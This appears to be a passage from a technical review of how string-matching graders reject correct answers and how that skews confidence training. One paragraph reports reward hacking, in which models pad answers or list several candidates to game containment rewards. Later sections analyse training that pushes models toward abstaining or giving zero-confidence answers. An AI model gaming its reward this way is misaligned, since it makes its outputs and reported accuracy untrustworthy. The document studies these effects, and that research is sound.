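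The same approach works much less well when answers take more varied forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three of these graders on WebInstruct-Verified, a more diverse set of questions. They accepted between 35% and 58% of correct answers, so *e* was between 42% and 65%, although nearly everything they accepted was correct. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that one widely used library handles small differences in format but has trouble with answers made up of several separate ranges or pairs of numbers. *TinyV* (2025) studied a grader that already recognised equivalent formulas. Differences in language caused most of its remaining false rejections, especially where the reference or the answer contained ordinary words. Trivia answers consist mostly of ordinary words, so even very good rules for numbers would probably not prevent most of their false rejections.

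### Answers with more or less detail

"1961" is a correct answer to "When was Barack Obama born?", but exact match marks it wrong if the reference is "August 4, 1961". Normalisation can't fix this, because the two strings contain different amounts of information. Storing several reference answers at different levels of detail does.

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) added less specific versions of the reference answers to 12,452 questions about people, places and other entities. A language model wrote these versions using short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list runs from "Westcliff-on-Sea" to "Essex" to "England". An answer counts as correct if it matches any level, and a separate informativeness score gives less credit to vaguer answers. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the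 added answers were true, although some were trivial or in the wrong order.

The gain depended on how models answered. With ordinary prompting, accuracy rose by only about 5 points, because models tended to give specific answers even when those answers were wrong. For the larger of the two models tested, 49.5% of answers matched the original reference and another 5.6% matched only a less specific one. If all these matches are right, the original references rejected about 10% of the correct answers just for being less specific.

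Yona and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and had a language model report what they had in common. If the samples give three different dates in 1958, for example, the final answer is "1958". With this method, the extra references raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. A grader with only the most specific reference would miss most of this less specific knowledge.

Vague answers are also easier to guess. A model can guess "Russia" as someone's birthplace from a Russian-sounding name alone. Storing less specific answers therefore reduces false rejections but makes a correct grade weaker evidence of knowledge. Under F1 matching, it can also cause wrong answers to be accepted. If "1958" is an accepted answer, the wrong date "May 19, 1958" has an F1 of 0.5 against it and would pass any threshold below 0.5.

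### Paraphrase and the limits of F1

The most detailed study of F1 is Bulian, Buck and colleagues' *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022). They collected 23,260 human ratings of SQuAD predictions that had failed exact match. Raters saw the question, the passage, a reference answer and the prediction, and judged whether the prediction would tell the questioner at least as much as the reference, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading. The prediction met this standard in 55% of the ratings.

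The ratings don't support treating F1, which runs from 0 to 1, as a measure of how correct an answer is. Bulian and colleagues describe the pattern inconsistently. They write in their introduction that the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable answers is similar across all F1 scores above zero, but later that almost all answers scoring above zero were acceptable. On either description, an answer with an F1 of 0.6 is not twice as likely to be right as one with 0.3.

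A completely wrong answer can get a high F1 score. One question is about the relationship that computer scientists believe holds between NP and co-NP, two classes of problems. The reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The prediction "P is not equal to NP" is about a different pair of classes, but it gets an F1 of 0.83 because it shares five of its six tokens with the reference.

F1 is also computed without the question. When asked what types of teachers are retiring the most, a system answered "secondary school", and the reference was "secondary school teachers". The answer is fine because the question already mentions teachers. If the question had been about schools, the two phrases would mean different things, but F1 would still be 0.8. Cases where the question matters seem to be uncommon on SQuAD. A classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on the ratings agreed with raters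 89.3% of the time when given only the two answers, and 90.7% when also given the question.

F1 is also symmetrical, so swapping the reference and the answer leaves the score unchanged, even though leaving out a detail is often worse than adding one. For example, one reference answer about Southern California's weather is "infrequent rain". The prediction "rain" leaves out the important word but still scores 0.67, the same as "infrequent rain" would score if the reference were "rain".

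One simple way to make F1 more accurate without a trained classifier is to choose its threshold using human ratings. On a held-out set, the usual threshold of 0.5 matched the raters' judgements for 76% of answers, and a threshold fitted to the training ratings matched them for 83%. Exact match rejects every answer in this set, so it matched the raters only on the 55% that they also rejected.

The other is to collect more references. SQuAD questions had three on average, and using all of them instead of one raised average F1 by about 7.5 points for each of three systems. Even with the full lists, exact match gave BiDAF, the weakest system, 71.6%, while human ratings gave it 83.3%, which implies an *e* of 14%. For the two stronger systems, *e* was 7% to 8%, lower than in the open-domain studies, because SQuAD supplies both the passage and several references. But writing more references is expensive,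 and no list can cover every paraphrase.

### Explanations around the answer

A response that contains the reference along with other words fails exact match. Two looser rules avoid this. Containment accepts any response that contains the whole reference, while token recall uses only the recall part of F1, so extra words don't lower the score. The two rules can give different results when the response has the reference's words in a different order. For example, "It was on 4 July 1960" has a token recall of 1 against "July 4, 1960" but fails containment.

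*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) compared these rules with human judgements of 1,200 responses. Four language models had answered questions from three datasets using retrieved passages. The annotators judged 961 of the responses correct. Exact match rejected 78% of these and accepted only 1 of the 239 incorrect responses.

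With a threshold of 0.5, F1 rejected about 61% of correct responses. The paper gives 39% as the share accepted in one place and the share rejected in another, but it must be the share accepted, because the median F1 of correct responses was 0.33 and so at least half fell below the threshold. Of the 448 correct responses with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% were simply more elaborate than the reference answer.

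Token recall averaged 0.85 on correct responses, compared with 0.45 for F1, but it also averaged higher on incorrect ones (0.23 compared with 0.10). Overall, its rank correlation with human judgement was 0.60, compared with 0.53 for containment, 0.47 for F1 and 0.27 for exact match.

The grading rule changed which system scored higher. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 scored 0.6% on exact match, while FiD, a smaller model trained on the dataset, scored 46.6%. On token recall, Llama-2 scored 59.3% and FiD scored 54.5%. Neither looser rule helps when a correct answer isn't on the reference list or uses entirely different words. Adlakha and colleagues found that every automatic method they tried had trouble grading responses to open-ended questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was.

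Containment doesn't distinguish the answer a model commits to from others it mentions. The table compares three responses to a question asking for the capital of Canada, where the reference is "Ottawa".

| Response | Exact match | F1 | Containment | Token recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Ottawa, Toronto or Montreal | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Toronto, not Ottawa | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

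Containment and token recall give all three responses full marks. F1 gives the correct sentence the lowest score and the denial the highest. Containment can also match part of a word if the program compares characters, so "Nigeria" counts as correct when the reference is "Niger". Comparing whole words fixes that error but doesn't help with lists or denials.

Models exploit this weakness when training rewards it. *MaskSearch* (2025), a paper on training models to search for information, reports that a model rewarded for token recall filled its answers with irrelevant material. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the model then listed several candidates within the limit. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that its model wrote very long answers to increase the chance of including the right one, so its developers switched to F1. The paper calls the original reward exact match, but a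 long answer can't pass exact match as usually defined, so the reward was probably a form of containment.

Containment may still be a better reward than exact match. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards, and exact match produced worse test results than containment or F1.

Another approach is to grade only the final answer, which the model puts in a marked place. Any explanation outside it then doesn't affect the score, and the model has less room to hedge between candidates, although it can still list several in the marked place. The grader must also recognise the marker. In Xin's tests, the four mathematics programs accepted between 0% and 75% of correct answers inside the box that many models use to mark a final answer. Some of those programs were not designed to read the box, but anyone who used one on boxed answers would have marked correct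 answers wrong.

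## Which confidence-training methods learn from string-matched grades?

At least three recent methods use grades from string matching to train models to state their confidence. Two grade short factual answers by exact match or token F1, and the third applies exact match to some questions about images. Most of the other methods train on mathematics, where good rules for comparing numbers reduce false rejections but don't eliminate them. Few papers report how many correct answers the grader rejected during training.

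### Where the grade enters training

Confidence training is any training that uses correctness grades to teach a model when to be confident, unsure or silent. One method leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate predictor. Developers collect the model's answers, grade each one 1 or 0, and train the predictor to estimate the grade from the question and the answer. The predictor can be a second language model or a probe, which is a small network that takes the first model's internal activations as input.

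*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared a probe with predictors that also fine-tune a copy of the language model. Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to outperform simpler methods that need no such training, and the gains slowed after about 5,000.

These predictors can also learn patterns in the grades that have little to do with whether a particular answer is true. In one experiment, Kapoor and colleagues kept the grades but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones, so the predictor could learn only which questions tended to get low grades. It still did about as well as a probe, though much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. If a string matcher often rejects correct dates, a predictor could learn to give low probabilities to questions that ask for dates. This is an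 inference, since the experiment did not use string-matched labels.

Developers can fine-tune a model on examples that each include a confidence label, and the model learns to produce similar labels for new questions. *R-Tuning* (2023) uses a simple version of this method. It splits the training data into a certain part and an uncertain part, then adds an expression of uncertainty to each example in the uncertain part.

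Numerical labels allow finer distinctions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sample 50 answers to each question and grade each one with an automated verifier. By default, an answer's target confidence is the average of its own grade and the share of the 50 answers that the verifier accepted. A false rejection therefore lowers the target for the rejected answer and, slightly, the targets for the other 49.

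Suppose 40 of the 50 answers are true. With accurate grading, each true answer gets a target of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. If the grader rejects 10 of the 40 and accepts no false answers, the acceptance rate falls to 0.6. The 30 accepted answers then get a target of 0.8, and the 10 rejected ones get (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3, the same as the false answers. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics, so these numbers only illustrate the calculation. Their method also copies reasoning and answers only from responses with a grade of 1, so a wrongly rejected response adds a low confidence value to the training data but not its reasoning or answer.

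In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and confidence values, and the training program calculates a reward for each attempt, based partly on the grade. Training makes high-reward outputs more likely, so the grade can change the stated confidence, the answer or both, depending on the method.

### RLCR's reward

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, trains both together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed it to fix a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The ordinary reward is simply the grade, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model had good reason to believe, and the model has no incentive to admit doubt. RLCR subtracts a Brier score from the grade:

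reward = grade − (*q* − grade)²

The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for an accepted answer and −*q*² for a rejected one. The table shows it at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 1.60 |

The difference is always 2*q*. When the grader wrongly rejects a true answer, the model loses more reward the more confident it was.

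Damani and colleagues prove that, whatever answer the model gives, its average reward is highest when its stated confidence equals the probability that the answer succeeds. They also prove that a model that states its confidence this way gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to succeed. The model therefore has no reason to give an easy wrong answer just to be well calibrated.

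The proof takes only a few lines of algebra. Let *a* be the chance that the grader accepts the answer. The model gets the first reward with probability *a* and the second with probability 1 − *a*, so

average reward = *a*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *a*)*q*² = *a*² − (*q* − *a*)²

The last expression is a rearrangement that shows both parts of the theorem. The squared difference is zero when *q* = *a*, leaving *a*², which increases with *a*.

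The theorem holds for any yes-or-no grade, even an inaccurate one. "Success" in the proof means that the grader accepts the answer, so under exact match the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals *a*, the chance of acceptance, rather than *p*, the chance that the answer is true.

The choice of the Brier score also matters, because it makes an honest attempt score slightly higher than a deliberately wrong answer. An answer that is certain to fail, given with zero confidence, earns a reward of 0. An answer with a 10% chance of acceptance, given with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average. The logarithmic score, another common way to score confidence, has no upper limit on its penalty. If RLCR used it instead, the same attempt would earn about −0.23 on average, and the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

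### The graders RLCR uses

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They used exact string match to decide whether each answer was correct. The training algorithm sampled 32 responses to each question and compared their rewards.

Each response put the reasoning, the answer, an analysis of possible errors and the stated confidence in separate marked sections. The grader checked only the answer section, which probably made *e* much lower than it is for models that reply in full sentences. A correct answer could still fail to match if it used a different name, date format or level of detail from the reference answer.

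The training data may also have produced more false rejections on some questions than on others. To create uncertainty, Damani and colleagues gave the model eight paragraphs with each question, including both of the paragraphs it needed in a third of the examples, only one in another third and neither in the rest. A model that answers correctly from memory has no passage from which to copy the reference's wording, so exact match may reject more of its correct answers. The paper's account of the data doesn't give separate rejection rates for the three groups.

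For testing, Damani and colleagues used exact match again on HotpotQA, but had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, grade answers to 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 4,326 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. This judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's extracted answer, and replied yes or no. RLCR's calibration scores therefore compare its confidence with exact-match grades on HotpotQA and with the judge's grades on TriviaQA.

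For the mathematics experiments, the developers started with Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems, and graded answers with Math-Verify, a rule-based library from Hugging Face. They found that errors by the automatic grader could be significant and could make training unstable. To reduce these errors, they kept only problems with numerical answers, which they said allowed "near-perfect automatic verification". After a further selection by difficulty, 15,000 problems remained.

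They describe no similar filter for the HotpotQA data. This matters because exact match can't recognise an alias, while Math-Verify can recognise some equivalent expressions. HotpotQA didn't necessarily have the higher rejection rate, though, since many of its answers are short names and models may learn the expected format quickly.

### Graders in other methods

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses token F1 to grade answers. The model first answers a question from TriviaQA, then reports its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence, using a logarithmic score. An answer counts as correct if its F1 against any accepted answer exceeds 0.5. The same rule applies to QAMPARI, a dataset whose questions each have several answers.

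The threshold accepts small differences in wording, but it still rejects many correct answers and accepts some wrong dates. If the reference is a single word, an answer containing that word passes only if it has at most one other token. "In 1995" passes against "1995", but "It was 1995" scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding only calibration can encourage deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, and they include *Rewarding Doubt* in this criticism. The criticism seems too broad, because *Rewarding Doubt* doesn't apply its reward to the answer. It better fits methods that use one reward to train both the answer and the confidence.

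Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of the problem in *Scaling with Confidence*. They tested SaySelf, an earlier method that they say rewards only a Brier score, on a small Llama model. The model's accuracy on their test set fell from 37.2% to 13.1%.

C3RL uses grades in three parts of its reward. The first is the grade itself. The second compares the grade with the model's stated confidence, from 1 to 10. The model gains reward if its confidence is above 5 and its answer is graded correct, or if its confidence is 5 or less and its answer is graded wrong, and loses reward otherwise. The third depends on how the untrained model performed in ten earlier attempts at the question. It adds reward for a correct answer if all ten attempts failed, and subtracts reward for a wrong answer if all ten succeeded. A grader that always rejects a correct answer's format would therefore place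 the question in the "all incorrect" group before training began.

Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing answers that are easy to check. Their grader uses regular expressions to find and compare answers. They kept only science problems with whole-number answers from WebInstruct-Verified, the dataset on which rule-based graders in other work rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. They also removed numerical questions if none of ten sampled responses was in a valid mathematical form. The rest of their training data is mathematics and logic problems rather than short factual questions.

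*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, gives an accuracy reward of 1 for a correct yes-or-no answer or an exact match on other visual questions. It uses a graded score for tasks with open answers. A Brier penalty then compares the model's confidence with the correctness of its answer.

The grades in SAVOR also determine when the model should decline to answer. SAVOR samples eight responses to each question. If most are graded wrong and their accuracy is below a set threshold, it treats the question as uncertain and rewards the model for saying "I am not sure." If it considers the question answerable, it penalizes that reply. Marking enough correct responses wrong could therefore turn the penalty into a reward.

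Other recent work trains on tasks where programs can check answers more easily. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CREDO, which uses mathematics and code as training data. CREDO calculates the model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, instead of asking the model to write a number. It trains that value to match a mixture of the answer's grade and the average grade of other answers to the same question.

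*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) had earlier trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, without referring to any particular answer. The models did this well and partly generalized to new tasks, where their probabilities were less well calibrated.

The table lists the graders used in training. "Unconfirmed" means the available evidence doesn't identify the grader, so those methods may or may not have used string matching.

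| Method | Training questions | What the grade affects | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | Answer and confidence | Exact match |
| RLCR, Damani and colleagues | Mathematics with numerical answers | Answer and confidence | Math-Verify |
| Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues | TriviaQA or QAMPARI | Confidence | Token F1 above 0.5 |
| SAVOR, Ding and colleagues | Questions about images | Answer, confidence and abstention | Exact match, yes-or-no check or graded score |
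| C3RL, Yang and colleagues | Mathematics, science and logic | Answer and confidence | Regular expressions |
| CalibSFT, Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | Confidence labels and choice of answers to copy | Automated verifier |
| CREDO, Fan and colleagues | Mathematics and code | Answer and confidence | Automated verifier |
| SaySelf (2024) | Unconfirmed | Confidence, through a Brier score | Unconfirmed |
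| *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* | Various tasks | Prediction of whether the model knows the answer | Unconfirmed |

None of these methods requires a particular grader. Wang and colleagues also trained models on mathematics with RLCR, C3RL and Rewarding Doubt, using an automated verifier. The risk of marking correct answers wrong therefore comes from the choice of training questions and grader, and each method's reward formula can be used with better labels.

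### A comparison with human grades

Kapoor and colleagues compared several graders before choosing one for their open-ended data. They took questions from five subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and removed the answer options so that Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat had to write its own answers. Some of the researchers then judged whether each answer was essentially equivalent to the reference.

They compared these judgements with three automatic methods: substring match (also called containment), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They gave the two GPT graders the question, the reference and the answer, and told them to ignore small differences in format but reject responses that gave two different answers. The table shows how far each method's estimate of the model's accuracy was from the human estimate, in percentage points.

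| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 14.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| World religions | 1.8 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | 5.4 | 13.8 |
| Anatomy | 1.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Average of the five | 4.5 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

On average, both language models came closer to the human estimate than substring match did, but GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than substring match in anatomy and mathematics, and GPT-4 was off by 14.5 points in philosophy. Kapoor and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because it was faster and cheaper.

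These figures are not false-rejection rates. They measure the size of the difference between *a* and *p*, which is

*a* − *p* = (1 − *p*)*f* − *pe*

The two kinds of error can therefore cancel in an accuracy estimate. Suppose that half of a model's answers are true and the grader mislabels 20% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The measured accuracy would be exactly right, but a fifth of the labels would be wrong, and a predictor trained on those labels would learn from all the errors.

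The comparison also provides little evidence about exact match, which rejects some answers that substring match accepts. It does support using a model grader instead of substring match for this kind of data, though a few of the paper's own authors did the human grading.

### The missing rejection rate

Papers on confidence training usually report accuracy and calibration as measured by their grader. They seldom report *e*, the share of correct training answers that the grader rejected. Without it, readers can't tell how many answers labeled wrong were actually correct.

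RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, for example, was 62.1% by exact match. If the grader accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones, the true accuracy would be 69%. If it rejected 25%, the true accuracy would be 83%. These rejection rates are hypothetical, since the real rate is unknown.

Rates from other studies are a poor substitute because *e* depends on how a model words its answers. Showing InstructGPT 64 examples of the expected format reduced its *e* from 82% to 55%. Reinforcement learning could change a model's wording even more, so a rate measured before training might be too high afterward. Researchers would need to check samples from before and after training.

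The samples would not have to be large. If the true rate were 20%, a random sample of 300 correct answers would estimate it with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. At RLCR's measured accuracy, people would need to grade at most about 500 responses to find 300 correct answers.

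## Do false rejections make a model less confident, or make it stop answering?

False rejections can do either, depending on the reward. A model that has to answer every question and state its confidence learns to understate the chance that it is right. This follows from the mathematics of the scoring rules, but no study appears to have isolated the effect in a trained model. If a model can say "I don't know" without a penalty, it may learn to say it even when it knows the answer. The evidence for this is more direct but limited. In one experiment, a model trained with a rule-based grader ended up declining about 96% of questions.

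### How the Brier score lowers confidence

RLCR's reward is highest, on average, when the stated confidence equals *a*, the chance that the grader accepts the answer. The Brier score on its own has the same optimum. It is (1 − *q*)² for an accepted answer and *q*² for a rejected one, so

average Brier score = *a*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *a*)*q*² = (*q* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

Lower scores are better, and only the squared difference depends on the stated confidence, *q*, so the score is lowest when *q* = *a*. The chance that the answer is true, *p*, affects the best stated confidence only by changing *a*.

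Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being true, and the grader rejects 30% of true answers but never accepts a false one. Then

*a* = 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63

If the grader marks 63% of a model's answers correct, the model gets an average Brier score of 0.306 by stating 0.9 confidence and a better score, 0.233, by stating 0.63. Training therefore pushes its stated confidence down to 0.63, although its answers are as accurate as before.

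A different proper scoring rule wouldn't help. A proper scoring rule gives the best average score when the stated probability equals the real probability of the event being scored. Here that event is acceptance by the grader, so every proper rule, including the logarithmic score in Rewarding Doubt, gives its best average score when the model states *a*.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compare rewards that share this optimum but differ in how they penalize errors on either side of it. Some penalize a model less for being 10 points overconfident than for being 10 points underconfident, and others do the reverse. In training runs on three small models, average confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction. A developer could perhaps offset false rejections with a reward that is more lenient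 on overconfidence, but without knowing *e* would have to guess the size of the offset. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grading noise "may seep into confidence estimates", but they don't measure how much. Their own grader for HotpotQA accepted answers that scored above 0.7 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap.

False acceptances push confidence the other way. The formula for *a* can be rearranged as

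*a* = *f* + (1 − *e* − *f*) × *p*

If *e* and *f* are the same for all answers, the trained confidence is a linear function of *p*. With *e* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.05, it rises from 0.05 for an answer that is certainly false to 0.70 for one that is certainly true. It equals *p* only at *p* = *f*/(*e* + *f*), or about 0.14. Less likely answers get slightly too much confidence, and more likely answers get too little, with the largest shortfall for those most likely to be true.

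These results describe the best possible score, which training may not reach. RLCR seems to have come close on HotpotQA, where Damani and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.03. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, so the model's average confidence was within about 3 points of its exact-match accuracy of 62.1%. If exact match rejected many true answers and accepted few false ones, the model's average confidence was lower than its true accuracy.

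The training algorithm can also bias a model's confidence. Both groups used versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The usual version divides each score's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Tan and colleagues removed this step because earlier work had found that it biases confidence.

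### Rejections that the model can predict

The figure of 0.63 is based on every correct answer having the same 30% risk of being rejected. But a string matcher always grades the same answer the same way against the same reference. Damani and colleagues point out that the grade is already determined once a model has written its answer, and any remaining probability reflects what the model can't work out. How far false rejections lower the model's confidence in a particular answer therefore depends on whether the model can predict them.

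Suppose a model writes half of its answers in a standard form and half in an unusual form. Each answer has a 90% chance of being true, and the grader accepts no false ones. It rejects 5% of the true answers in the standard form and 55% of those in the unusual form, so it still rejects 30% of true answers overall.

| Form of the answer | *p* | *e* | Trained confidence if the model can tell the forms apart | Trained confidence if it can't |
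|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.63 |
| Unusual | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.405 | 0.63 |

A model lowers its confidence in all its answers if it can't predict which form the grader tends to reject. A model that can predict this will state a confidence of 0.855 for the standard form and 0.405 for the unusual one, even though the answers are equally likely to be true. Training favours separating the two forms because doing so lowers the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.182.

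False rejections distort the ranking of answers by confidence more when they are predictable. If every answer faces the same risk of false rejection, answers that are more likely to be true still get higher confidence. But with the two rates in the table, an answer in the standard form with a 50% chance of being true gets a confidence of 0.475, while an unusually worded answer with a 90% chance gets 0.405. Someone who checked the least confident answers first would therefore start with the one more likely to be true.

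Models can probably predict some false rejections. Kapoor and colleagues' experiment with wrong answers suggests that the question alone may be enough, for instance if it has several right answers and the dataset lists only one. A model that states its confidence after answering, as in RLCR, can also use the wording of its answer, such as a full sentence where a name would do. A model that has to predict whether it knows the answer before writing one can use only the question.

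Other rejections are hard to predict. A model has no obvious way to detect that a dataset's stored answer to a particular question is wrong, unless the question recurs in training and the model memorises the result. Most datasets probably produce both predictable and unpredictable rejections, so training would lower confidence somewhat for all answers, and further for those with recognisable signs of likely rejection. No experiment appears to have tested this by comparing a trained model's confidence in equally true answers that are worded differently.

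### Using F1 as the target for confidence

The derivation so far assumes a grade of 0 or 1. If a developer trains confidence directly on token F1, the penalty becomes (*q* − F1)², and its average is lowest when *q* equals the answer's average F1. The model then learns to predict how much its answer's wording will overlap with the reference, rather than the chance that the answer is true.

The sentence "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" has an F1 of 0.25 against the reference "1995". A model trained to predict its raw F1 would learn to state a confidence of 0.25 in this answer if it always worded it this way, even if it were certain. If the model has narrowed the date of the fiftieth star on the flag to July 4 in either 1959 or 1960 and picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of an F1 of 1 and a 50% chance of 0.67, for an average of 0.83. It would therefore learn to state much higher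 confidence in a guess between two dates than in an answer it knows.

Turning F1 into a yes-or-no grade does not necessarily help. Rewarding Doubt accepts answers with an F1 above 0.5, which makes *q* = *a* the optimum again. But both dates in the example would pass against a reference of "July 4, 1960", so the best confidence for the coin toss would be 1. The sentence about Michael Jordan would never pass, so its best confidence would be 0. These results follow from the scoring rules and do not show how often such cases occur in training.

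### When declining becomes the better choice

Some methods let the model decline to answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give a reward of +1 for an answer that the grader accepts, 0 for an expression of uncertainty such as "I don't know" and −1 for an answer that it rejects. The average reward for answering is

*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

This is positive only if *a* is above 1/2. With accurate grading, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the grader rejects some true answers and accepts no false ones, *a* is *p*(1 − *e*), and answering pays only if

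*p* > 1 / [2(1 − *e*)]

At *e* = 0.3, a model needs about a 0.71 chance of being right before answering is better than saying nothing. A model with a 70% chance gets an average reward of −0.02 for answering, so it does better to say nothing. Under the Brier score, the same false rejections would have lowered its confidence from 0.70 to 0.49. At *e* = 0.5, even an answer that is certain to be true gets an average reward of 0, so answering is never better than saying nothing. Occasional false acceptances don't change this, because a true answer is still accepted only half the time.

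A larger penalty for wrong answers makes the problem worse. Tan and colleagues describe a framework, developed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a rejected answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of acceptance is above *t*. A developer might set *t* at 0.75, which gives a penalty of 3, for a medical or legal system that should answer only when it is fairly sure. If the grader rejects a fraction *e* of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the model's chance of being right, *p*, must exceed *t*/(1 − *e*) for answering to be worthwhile. The table shows this threshold.

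| Share of true answers rejected (*e*) | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | Never pays |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | Never pays |
| 0.5 | Never pays | Never pays |

With a penalty of 9, a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers would be enough to make not answering the best policy on every question. A grader that works acceptably with mild penalties could therefore be unusable with strict ones.

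GRPO applies the same rule within each group of responses. Suppose the model gives eight responses to a question, of which six are true, one is false and one is "I don't know". With accurate grading, the average reward is 5/8, and the abstention falls below it, so training makes abstention less likely. If the grader rejects four of the six true answers, the average drops to −3/8. The abstention is now above average, so training makes it more likely, even though the model usually got the question right. The two accepted answers are even further above average, so the model could also learn to avoid rejection by using the wording that the grader accepts.

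As the example shows, a group with two accepted answers can still favour abstention if it contains enough rejected ones. So Wei and colleagues' description of groups with an abstention and at least one correct answer as discouraging abstention isn't always true.

Once a model abstains on many questions, it may have difficulty learning to answer them again. If all the responses in a group are "I don't know", they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question about which answers would pass.

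### What abstention depends on

False rejections encourage abstaining only if abstaining scores better than a rejected answer. Wei and colleagues also tested a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The model soon stopped abstaining almost entirely. Under this reward, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however unreliable the grader is.

A model may also abstain more often without being specifically rewarded for it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a yes-or-no reward based on whether a response conflicts with documents from the web. It attributes some of the model's abstention to reinforcement learning making incorrect answers less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses become more likely, including abstentions the model had learned earlier. The same should happen when a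 grader marks correct answers wrong, but the paper doesn't test string matching, because its method compares responses with documents rather than with a reference answer.

A confidence reward can itself create a threshold below which a model scores better by giving a useless answer than by trying. Tan and colleagues tested a version of RLCR's reward that doubles the Brier penalty. With the best choice of confidence, the average reward is *a*(2*a* − 1), which is negative when *a* is below 1/2. The model can always get about 0 by giving a useless answer with almost no confidence, so an honest attempt earns a higher reward only when *a* is above 1/2. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one moves the threshold to about 0.65. RLCR's original reward has no such threshold because its average is *a*², which is never negative.

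The table shows the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, after training with each reward on HotpotQA questions. Relevant paragraphs were removed from some of the questions, as in RLCR's training data.

| Reward | Answering pays if *a* is above | Both paragraphs kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No threshold | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | No threshold | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
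| Double Brier penalty | 0.50 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The double penalty reduced accuracy by about 16% compared with the correctness-only reward when the model had both paragraphs, and by 54% when it had neither. Some responses at the end of training were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The model therefore gave up more often on harder questions, as the algebra predicts. False rejections would add to this effect by making questions look harder than they are, although Tan and colleagues didn't vary the grader.

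The same rewards had very different effects on other data. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, the double penalty reduced accuracy on the easiest third from about 53% to nearly zero. On Big-Math, it made almost no difference, even on hard problems the model got right only about a third of the time. The threshold shows when giving up earns more reward than answering, but a model won't necessarily learn to give up during training.

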